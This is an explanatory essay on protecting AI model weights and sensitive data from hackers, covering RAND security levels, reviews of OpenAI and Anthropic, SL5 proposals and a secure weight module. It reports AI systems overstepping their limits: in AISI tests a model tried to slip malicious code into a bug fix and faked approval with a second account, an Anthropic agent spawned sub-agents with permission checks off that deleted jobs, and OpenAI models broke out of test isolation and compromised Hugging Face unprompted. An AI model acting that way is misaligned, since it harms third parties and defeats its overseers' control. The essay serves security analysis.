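# Cybersecurity research needed to protect sensitive data and AI models from hacking

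## What has to be protected, from whom, and how well it is protected now

Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and the data on them from people who would read, change or destroy that data without permission. For decades the data most worth stealing were records such as bank details, medical files, engineering drawings and diplomatic cables. Companies that train advanced AI now also have to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

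The weights are stored in data centres that use much the same processors, operating systems and network equipment as everyone else. Skilled attackers, especially those working for states, can still break into such systems. The New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (relayed by AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

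Specialists disagree about the remedy. Some think only research breakthroughs, in effect new foundations for computing, will keep such attackers out. Others think organisations could stop most of them by fully applying existing methods. A more pessimistic group expects some thefts to succeed regardless and wants plans that assume this. Judging between these views requires knowing what there is to steal, who is after it and how good the present defences are.

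### What there is to steal

Personal and business data are familiar targets. A thief who copies a hospital's records or a manufacturer's designs can sell them or use them for blackmail or competition. Owners can sometimes limit the loss afterwards, as when a bank cancels stolen card numbers, but a hospital cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again.

AI services also collect sensitive data through prompts, the requests that users type in. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten a contract sends the contract to the provider's servers, which need the readable text to answer. Training data, the text, images and human ratings from which a model learns, can also contain personal information. A competitor who obtained it would learn what the developer chose to collect and pay for.

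Model weights are an unusual target because they hold the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model in one long list of numbers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with a copy and enough suitable chips can use the model without training it.

Encryption protects a model's weights less well than it protects rarely used data, such as an archive of old tax returns, which can stay encrypted nearly all the time. To produce each word of an answer, a processor multiplies numbers that represent the user's text by the weights, and ordinary processors can do that only with unencrypted values. A company can encrypt the stored file, but it must keep a decrypted copy in the memory of every group of chips that serves the model for as long as the service runs.

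A thief can also bypass or weaken most of a stolen model's safeguards. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and they use separate filter programs, called classifiers, to block some questions and answers. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a thief can use the model without them. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, but a thief can weaken it with a modest amount of further training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes the same weakness in models whose developers publish the weights.

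Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of Mythos 5's skill at attacking computers. The two models have the same weights. The difference, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), is that Fable 5 runs behind broader blocking classifiers. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

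The same commentary describes tests that give some idea of what that could mean. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. The testers could stop these runs, but the owner of a model cannot disable a stolen copy of its weights.

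Laboratories also have to protect know-how that isn't contained in any single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers this know-how, which is spread across source code, documents, messages and employees' memories. An employee could give some of it away in a brief conversation. In early 2023, hackers broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology and stole details of its design. They apparently got no training data or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). Model weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are stored in files and a company can limit access to a file to a few guarded points.

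### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers sort data into three states. Data at rest are stored on a disk or other device. Data in transit are moving over a network. Data in use are in a computer's memory while a processor works on them.

Encryption protects stored data and data in transit well because the owner can keep the key away from the data. Someone who steals a switched-off laptop with an encrypted drive gets only scrambled bytes, as does someone who taps the line between a browser and a bank. Once the laptop is on and its owner has opened a document, the readable text is in memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy it. So can anyone with the right equipment and physical access to the memory chips. On a rented cloud server, those people may include the cloud company's administrators.

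Data in use is therefore the weak point for both prompts and weights, especially weights, because a popular model runs all day in many places. Chip makers try to protect data in use with a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and encrypts.

Encryption protects stored and transmitted data, but that protection may not last. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies. The NSA added that adversaries already collect encrypted material to read once they can. A secret that must be kept for twenty years is therefore more at risk than one that matters for only a week, even if both are sent over the same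 encrypted connection today.

### Trust, flaws, leaks and insiders

A few terms recur in every argument about these defences.

The *trusted computing base* of a system is all the hardware, software and people that must work as intended for the system to be secure. They are "trusted" in the sense that security depends on them, whether or not anyone has checked them. A person who looks up a bank balance on a phone relies on the phone's chip, its operating system, the bank's app and the bank's administrators. A game on the same phone is outside the base as long as the operating system isolates it from the bank's app. Security engineers want the base to be small so that they can examine it thoroughly. The base for a large AI model is large. It includes the chips and their built-in software, an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, the programs that spread work over thousands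 of machines, and every employee who can change any of these.

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know of it or have a fix. For example, a phone's messaging app might mishandle a certain kind of malformed picture, so that anyone who sends one can take over the app. Installing every update wouldn't protect the phone's owner, because no update fixes the flaw yet. Attackers often need a sequence of flaws, called an attack chain, with one to get into the app, another to get from the app into the operating system, and perhaps a third to reach the next machine. Chains of new zero-days are so expensive that mainly states use them.

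A *side channel* leaks information through something other than the intended output, such as timing, power use, radiation or a shared component. For example, a carelessly written program might check a password letter by letter and stop at the first mistake. It accepts only the correct password and never displays it, but a guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure this difference tries all 26 letters in the first position, keeps the slowest and moves on to the next position. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, plus repeats to average out noise in the timing, while blind guessing could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

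An *insider threat* comes from someone with legitimate access, such as a sales manager who copies the customer list the week before joining a competitor. The manager's login is valid, so there is no break-in to detect. Outside contractors fall somewhere between insiders and outsiders. In April 2026, according to the commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a collection platform and obtained a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. This was enough because the contractors could use the models but had no copy of the weights.

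### Attackers and security levels

Most discussions of how well a laboratory guards its weights use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined what it would take to stop different kinds of thieves. RAND, a US research institute with long ties to national security, produced the work with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular.

The researchers first identified 38 distinct methods of attack. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary, follows the report in grouping them into nine categories. One is running unauthorised code, which includes exploiting both zero-days and old flaws that the victim never patched. Others are the theft of login credentials, tampering with suppliers' products, physical entry and human intelligence work such as bribery. A laboratory with perfect software could still lose its weights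 to a bribed technician. The researchers then estimated how feasible each method would be for attackers of different strengths, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains.

They sorted the attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each to a security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker class | Who it covers | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
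|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with basic knowledge, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly states | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
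| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The steps between levels are uneven. An attacker at the top of OC5 has a thousand times the budget of one at the top of OC3, along with advantages that money alone does not buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Nevo and colleagues also worded their top security level more cautiously than the rest. They say a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart most attackers of the matching class, but for SL5 they require only that someone could plausibly claim this. Engineers have since begun to write a detailed standard for SL5.

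A level on this scale is a judgement about a whole organisation. No authority inspects the organisation and certifies its level, and two competent assessors could disagree by half a level. The scale also does not specify which level a given model needs. RAND's later work on algorithmic insights kept the same structure, with 44 attack methods and five levels. RAND states explicitly that the levels describe the protection likely to be necessary against a chosen attacker, and it leaves the choice of attacker to the reader.

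The OC classes rank attackers by their people, time and money, which has become a less reliable measure since 2024 because AI now does part of the work. Artex, the tool in the suspected Chinese operation, can automate attacks and let hackers target many organisations, according to AsiaOne. If software does the work of ten professionals, an attacker with an OC2 budget may perform like OC3, and a laboratory can become less secure even though its defences haven't changed.

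### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's account of the report, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Security at that level is enough, or nearly enough, to keep out criminal groups, but too weak to stop skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

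Reuters could not independently verify the report, and Anthropic disputed how it characterised the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection has some force, because laboratories keep many defences secret for good reasons and an outside assessor will miss some of them. But an outside assessor will also miss unpatched machines and forgotten accounts, so the reviews could make security look either worse or better than it is.

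Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and the commentary on it sets out which attackers the company promises to protect its model weights against. Its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no developer of the most advanced models, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. The remaining dispute is over whether the two companies fully reach SL3, since nobody involved argues that they reach SL4.

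Anthropic could fall short of SL3 in its treatment of insiders. It first put ASL-3 into force in May 2025, with the model Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025), and narrowed the standard the same month. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy defined the insiders still in scope as people without access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's third class includes insiders, and the most obvious one to worry about is an employee with access to those systems. Anthropic may well have controls that would stop such a person, but it does not promise that they will.

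The August report lists ten controls on the weights. Two people must approve any access to the weights. Machines run only programs on an approved list, staff log in with physical security keys, and holders of powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Caps on outgoing bandwidth limit how fast data can leave. The remaining controls restrict which devices, places and parts of the network can reach sensitive systems, and monitor centrally for unusual behaviour. Security engineers have known all of these techniques for years. Outsiders cannot easily tell how completely Anthropic applies them, because the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten and did not indicate which six.

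One incident in the report shows that security controls can leave some activity uncovered. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended job on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely block the same sequence today, though monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of the sensitive clusters. Because such an agent has an insider's access, a thief who could steer it would not have to steal a password.

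Evidence on OpenAI's defences comes mostly from people who got past them. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into the company with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They did so as part of a bug-hunting program, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). The break-in proves that a way in existed, but it doesn't show how far the model weights were from the point of entry. Still, three people is well under the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 attacker category, which its SL3 security level is supposed to withstand.

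Both the laboratories and their critics expect the threat to grow. According to the commentary, Anthropic names several trends behind this. New computing capacity is coming from many providers, whose security varies in quality. Models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use them too. Finally, as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation (training a rival model on a model's answers) harder, stealing the weights becomes a comparatively easy way to get the model without its safeguards.

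Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that the companies have started recruiting from the intelligence agencies, with OpenAI said to be hiring from the CIA. A higher level of security would demand more than this, according to Rosen, whose proposals are described in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). They include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and its own specialists. These measures could slow the development of new models, which helps to explain why competing companies have not already taken them.

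## The case that new foundations are needed

Some specialists doubt that any company could reach SL5 with equipment it can buy. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". They did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Someone would first have to develop part of the equipment, probably with help from national security agencies.

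The researchers had interviewed about thirty experts, who disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 list by Nevo and colleagues also leaves out any measure that required novel research or might prove infeasible. By their account, the work still missing in 2024 was mostly engineering. Their judgment is not enough to support the stronger claim that security against states needs research breakthroughs.

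### Why the weights cannot simply stay offline

The 2024 judgment applies to systems connected to the internet, and many valuable secrets never need to be on such a system. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) gives two examples. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites can keep their master keys on machines with no internet connection, and can split a key among several people who must cooperate to use it. Cryptocurrency owners can also store their keys offline. Model weights, however, are useful almost only when they are online, because customers have to reach the machines that run the model and researchers have to work with the weights to train the next one.

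OpenAI proposed six measures in response:

1. Extend trusted computing to AI chips, so that weights stay encrypted until they reach a chip that can prove its identity.
2. Isolate sensitive networks from the internet, and isolate each cloud customer from the others and from the cloud company's own staff.
3. Tighten operations and physical security at data centres, with research into remote "kill switches" that would cut off a site or wipe its data.
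4. Write audit standards specific to AI.
5. Use AI for defence, for example to read security logs too large for human analysts.
6. Build in redundancy, and keep researching ways to defeat the other measures.

Most of this extended existing practice. The exception was trusted computing for AI chips, early versions of which were just reaching the market. OpenAI warned that success was "far from given", since the equivalent technology on ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities. It also wrote that no security is perfect and that the design should assume individual controls will fail. Two and a half years later, by Faisal's account, reviewers placed the company at or just below SL3. The measures could be insufficient, or OpenAI could still be applying them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

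### The argument

The people who want new foundations rarely set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. An attacker needs one way in, while a defender has to close all of them.
2. The weights depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.
3. Patches remove single flaws and leave in place whatever keeps producing them.
4. AI makes attacks cheaper.

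If all four are true, defenders will not keep a leading state out for long just by using today's components more carefully. They would need components that cannot fail in the usual ways, or a design that depends on far fewer components.

The claim that an attacker needs only one way in has good support. Nevo and colleagues treat their categories of attack as largely separate routes to the weights, so spending more on software security does not protect a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine. Their examples include the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. Few people would have listed that computer among the company's defences. But a patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years, so routine updating would have closed this way in.

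*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda that researchers at Irregular, RAND and other organisations drew up after consulting more than twenty specialists. It states that even the most advanced trusted execution environments depend on "a stack of dozens of components", and that an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. The stack includes drivers, an operating system and usually a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several customers. The claim probably doesn't hold for every component, because a flaw in a driver often gives an attacker only a foothold, which is why states build attack chains.

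Nevo and colleagues looked at OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's servers use to encrypt their internet traffic. Its maintainers reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years, or about one every five months, even though many skilled people read the code. Across all software, almost 30,000 flaws rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity were reported in a decade, or about eight a day. These counts are consistent with the view that patching doesn't stop new flaws from appearing, because programmers keep adding code and writing it in languages that permit the same mistakes. They don't prove it, because the number of reported flaws also rises when more people look for them.

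There is less agreement about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic slowed the release of Mythos 5 because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that advanced AI could speed up both attack and defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The case for pessimism is mostly about timing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, argues that attackers can use a new tool against existing flaws at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval, coordinate and install it on critical systems. That would give attackers a lead after each advance in AI, though not necessarily a permanent one.

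### The arithmetic of many components

A system that depends on many components can be likely to fail even if each one looks reliable. Suppose the weights stay safe only if forty components all hold, and each has a 98% chance of lasting a year without a breach. If the components fail independently, the chance that all forty last the year is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the system would be more likely than not to fail within the year.

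| Chance that each component holds for a year | Chance that all 40 hold | Chance that all 5 hold, in a smaller system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

Each of the forty components would need about a 99.975% chance of holding each year, or one failure in roughly 4,000 years, for all forty to have a 99% chance of holding through a given year. Cutting the number of components from forty to five lowers the overall risk as much as making each of the forty eight times less likely to fail. This is why people who think new foundations are needed care more about shrinking the trusted computing base than about hardening every part of it.

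By the figures in the same table, if AI helps attackers enough to lower each component's chance from 0.99 to 0.98, the system's chance falls from 0.67 to 0.45. If AI helps defenders find and fix flaws until each component reaches 0.999, the system's chance rises to 0.96.

These probabilities are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a given driver or login system withstands a year of attacks by a leading intelligence service. The assumption of independence also leaves out several things.

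Components often fail together. For example, many programs contain the same copy of OpenSSL, so one flaw exposes them all. Because failures cluster in the same years, the forty-part system is safer than calculated. If all forty components always failed together, the chance of a safe year would be 0.98 rather than 0.45.

Attackers also choose what to attack, so the 2% is not a natural failure rate like that of a light bulb. A component may survive for years because no serious attacker has tried to break it. A state that wants a particular model will study the whole system and work on the weakest part, then the next weakest. The true odds for that target in that year could be much worse than any average.

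The calculation also ignores layering. It assumes that breaking any one component is enough, whereas a good design makes the attacker defeat several defences in a row. Nevo and colleagues ask for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each of eight layers, and the layers are independent, the attacker gets through all of them about once in 256 attempts. Shared flaws weaken this protection the most. If all eight layers run on the same operating system, one flaw in it might defeat them all, moving the attacker's odds back towards one in two.

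The arithmetic is a good argument against long chains of trusted parts, but it does not show that the remedy requires new science. Independent layers built from existing products would also improve the odds, if someone can make them independent in practice.

### A national sprint and a draft standard

Nevo thinks companies will not pay for this on their own, because a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model. For instance, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want the U.S. government to treat AI labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

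Nevo proposes a "national AI security sprint" of two to three years, led from the White House, with work on hardware, software, personnel, facilities and security operations. The software work would include tools that rewrite old code into safer forms and formal verification methods that engineers could use without special training. In hardware, Nevo wants research on chips and whole clusters that resist physical attack and do not leak information through side channels. Government specialists would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days and real insider credentials. Nevo calls the aim "optionality", meaning that the country would have the tools ready to raise security quickly if a model turned out to need it, but nobody would have to use them now.

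Besides the sprint, Nevo proposes that the US government release anti-tamper technology that it has so far been reluctant to share. If that technology works on AI chips, part of the missing foundation already exists but is classified, and industry needs access to it more than it needs new science.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security strategists, has worked out the same aim in more detail. It began work in March 2025 with specialists from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies. In March 2026 it published a first draft (version 0.1) of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. The draft is meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and changing chip designs. The Institute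 for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker of RAND's OC5 class, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. They want to stop this attacker from reading or tampering with the model weights, the research behind them, or the models' inputs and outputs, and to keep the systems running.

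They mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own research. At that point, they argue, more of a model's value comes from work inside the company than from sales to customers, so the company could accept cutting the model off from the outside world. The draft therefore puts the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, allows only tested and signed code to run there, and limits how much data can leave.

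Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depends on a trusted execution environment in the server's ordinary processor, and that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Current products also cannot prevent what they call composition attacks, in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. They offer two possible ways around this: a research design that removes the ordinary processor from the trusted computing base, and a restriction to bundles of operations that engineers have checked in combination.

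They use the word "breakthroughs" for only one problem, detecting hostile content in data that a laboratory brings in from outside. They write that today's best defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they are unsure whether good enough ones will ever appear. They also leave open whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand such an attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. The team has continued working since the draft and, according to MATS, a research training programme, is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with the laboratories.

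RAND has become more optimistic about one kind of facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings that only run finished models, and says that organisations could build them today with proven technologies. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This narrows the 2024 judgment without contradicting it. A state or company that accepts those limits may not need new foundations, but a service that millions of people use over the internet still might.

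### The secure weight module

Nevo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers of such services should imitate the hardware security module, a sealed device that banks and other organisations use to guard cryptographic keys. The device signs messages that a bank's computers send it without ever releasing the key, so even an intruder who controls every computer around it can only request more signatures.

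Gekker and colleagues propose the same arrangement for a model. Their *secure weight module* would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside one tamper-resistant device. Before sending the weights, the developer would use attestation to check that the module is genuine and correctly configured. The module would then store the weights in memory that can be written only once. A user's text would enter through a minimal interface, fixed circuits would run the model on it, and the answer would leave through the same interface. The module would have no command for reading out the weights.

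"Fixed-function" means the circuits can carry out only the operations needed to run a model. An ordinary AI chip accepts general instructions, so an attacker who gains control of it can make it copy the weights elsewhere. The proposed module has no operating system, hypervisor or drivers to take over. Separate areas would hold the weights and the user's data, with only fixed pathways between them, which should also rule out many composition attacks. An independent monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations. If someone tried to open or probe the enclosure, sensors would detect this and the module would erase its secrets.

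In the arithmetic, the module replaces a long chain of components with a very short one. It might also be simple enough to verify formally, which Gekker and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors and complicated internal designs. However, a flaw in the module would matter more, because there would be far fewer other defenses if it failed.

Specialised chips for running models are already on the market or close to it. Taalas makes chips with a single model's weights built permanently into the silicon. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that they produce about 17,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of a general-purpose AI chip. Giving up flexibility evidently doesn't have to make a chip slow. But anyone who owns such a chip has the weights in physical form, and its speed doesn't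 show whether a well-equipped laboratory could read them out.

### What remains unsolved in the module

An AI module is harder to protect at its interface than a bank's sealed device. After decades of research, cryptographers can show that signatures reveal nothing useful about the key. Gekker and colleagues point out that no comparable body of work exists for AI models, whose answers do reveal something about the weights. A module could return only the few most likely next words instead of the probabilities of all of them, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, add a little random noise, or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Several of these measures would make the service less useful to honest customers. None would clearly stop distillation, because the service must still provide the answers that a rival would train on.

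The accelerator would also be hard to build, because existing security modules contain fairly simple chips, and this one would have to enclose the equivalent of a full AI processor and, if possible, lose less than 10% of its performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips give off much more heat than the hardware engineers usually seal in protective enclosures, and that every path that lets heat out is a possible weak point in the enclosure. Existing anti-tamper methods have had little testing on such chips.

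Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop. The current US standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with attacks by leading states explicitly in mind. Engineers would therefore first have to specify what resisting such attacks requires, including those that measure a chip's power use and radio emissions. If the work had started when the agenda appeared in July 2026, it would finish between January 2028 and July 2030. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 falls within that range, but a complete module also needs the accelerator and the interface, and Gekker and colleagues expect the module to take several years to reach production.

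Someone also has to hold the keys, and in today's trusted execution environments that is the hardware maker by default. A government or a rival developer may not accept this. The module's built-in software will need updates, and each update changes the measurements that attestation relies on, so a careless update procedure could open the security gap that the module is meant to close.

A module for running finished models would also do little to protect the machines that train them. Training produces the weights, and researchers need more flexible access to them than a minimal interface allows. A thief who found the sealed copies too hard to reach would turn to the training cluster, which runs many layers of ordinary software. This is a problem for the position because Thiergart and colleagues most want to protect a laboratory whose models do research internally.

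The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted thought the module was important but would take a lot of effort for what it would deliver. They scored its importance at 35.5, almost the same as the 36.8 for better methods of auditing AI companies' security. The agenda then calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing each score by the estimated effort and by a factor that grows with the number of existing projects. The module scored 0.03 on this measure, compared with 1.74 for auditing.

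## The case that known methods, fully applied, would do most of the work

Auditors attack the company's systems, review the settings and check whether staff follow the written policy. Most of this work needs no new science. The high score for auditing therefore fits the view that laboratories are vulnerable mainly because they haven't fully applied known security methods. People who hold this view expect money, rules and persistence to improve security more than inventions would.

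### Old weaknesses

Breaking in through a reused password or an unpatched server takes little effort, so even a state that has zero-days has reason to try that first. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in September 2026 that AI has exposed long-standing problems in cybersecurity rather than creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, likewise lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among decades-old problems.

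OpenAI also reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that recent testing failures at the leading laboratories came from faulty test environments rather than from models outsmarting the people testing them, and that security standards written years ago could have prevented these failures.

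Engineers have long known how to isolate a test network, so Thallam is probably right about most of the repair. But OpenAI had controls, and the models got past them. A company can fix an unused control by switching it on, but discovering that an existing control doesn't work takes skilled testing.

How much of this applies to attacks by states is less clear. Most known breaches involve criminals attacking ordinary companies. If a state uses an unknown flaw and nobody notices, the intrusion never enters the statistics. Most intrusions could therefore exploit old weaknesses even if the few aimed at model weights do not.

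Fully applying known methods would still help in that case. Once a laboratory closes the easy ways in, most criminals have no other way in, and a state has to use zero-days, which lose much of their value when a victim detects them. Reviewers placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so both probably still have easy ways in to close. AI tools that find and repair flaws could speed up that work, and OpenAI thinks these tools currently give defenders a brief advantage.

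### Why known controls go unused

Gekker and colleagues note that organisations delay or skip existing fixes because the fixes cost money, are hard to fit into running systems, or need staff the organisations lack. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The report covered organisations in general, so its figures are weak evidence about AI laboratories.

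Anthropic has given some support to Nevo's point that heavy spending on security puts a company behind its rivals. It acknowledged competitive pressure when it weakened its safety commitments in 2026, according to Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, calls the problem tractable with enough investment and a partnership between government and industry, but estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development, which gives a company a reason to leave the work to someone else.

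If competition is the main obstacle, the remedy is a subsidy, or a government requirement of the kind Neuberger wants, that applies to all competitors. Without one, competition would also slow the adoption of new inventions. A laboratory that won't delay its researchers by requiring a second person's approval is unlikely to accept a sealed module that slows its chips by up to 10%. New technology would avoid this problem only if it put the laboratories that adopted it at little disadvantage, for example if chip makers sold processors with memory encryption already switched on and no noticeable loss of speed.

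### What the experts ranked

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues shows what a group of specialists would do first. The researchers invited 30 people to preliminary interviews and spoke to five, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as follows:

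cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which gets the same share of the credit as each project already under way. The researchers converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. A 5 counts ten times as much as a 4.

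| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with laboratories | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Permission rules for AI agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Secure weight module | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification of security properties | 35.2 | 0.03 |
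| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Incident response playbooks | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| Public hub of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The experts gave their two highest scores for importance to deterring theft and sharing intelligence, which need political decisions more than inventions. They evidently thought new technology mattered too, since confidential computing, the secure weight module and formal verification all ranked in the top ten.

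The projects rated most cost-effective are more modest. A resource hub would collect guidance and training material in one public place. Red-teaming specifications would set a minimum standard for tests in which hired people attack a company's defences as a real enemy would. Incident playbooks would set out what staff should do after a theft or break-in. The agenda's published top ten leaves out auditing, although auditing's score would put it second.

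This ranking doesn't show that low-effort projects would provide most of the protection. The hub's importance score is lower than it would be if every expert had given it a 4. It leads on cost-effectiveness because the formula divides by about 4 for the hub and by roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. Confidential computing takes more effort, and large partnerships, including Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, are already working on it. The formula helps someone decide where one more project would add most, but it doesn't show which projects the field needs in order to stop an attack by a state.

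The small panel also makes the ranking unreliable. At most 14 people rated each project, so changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises the average by at least 6.4 points. Two such changes would have moved formal verification from ninth place on the published importance list to first.

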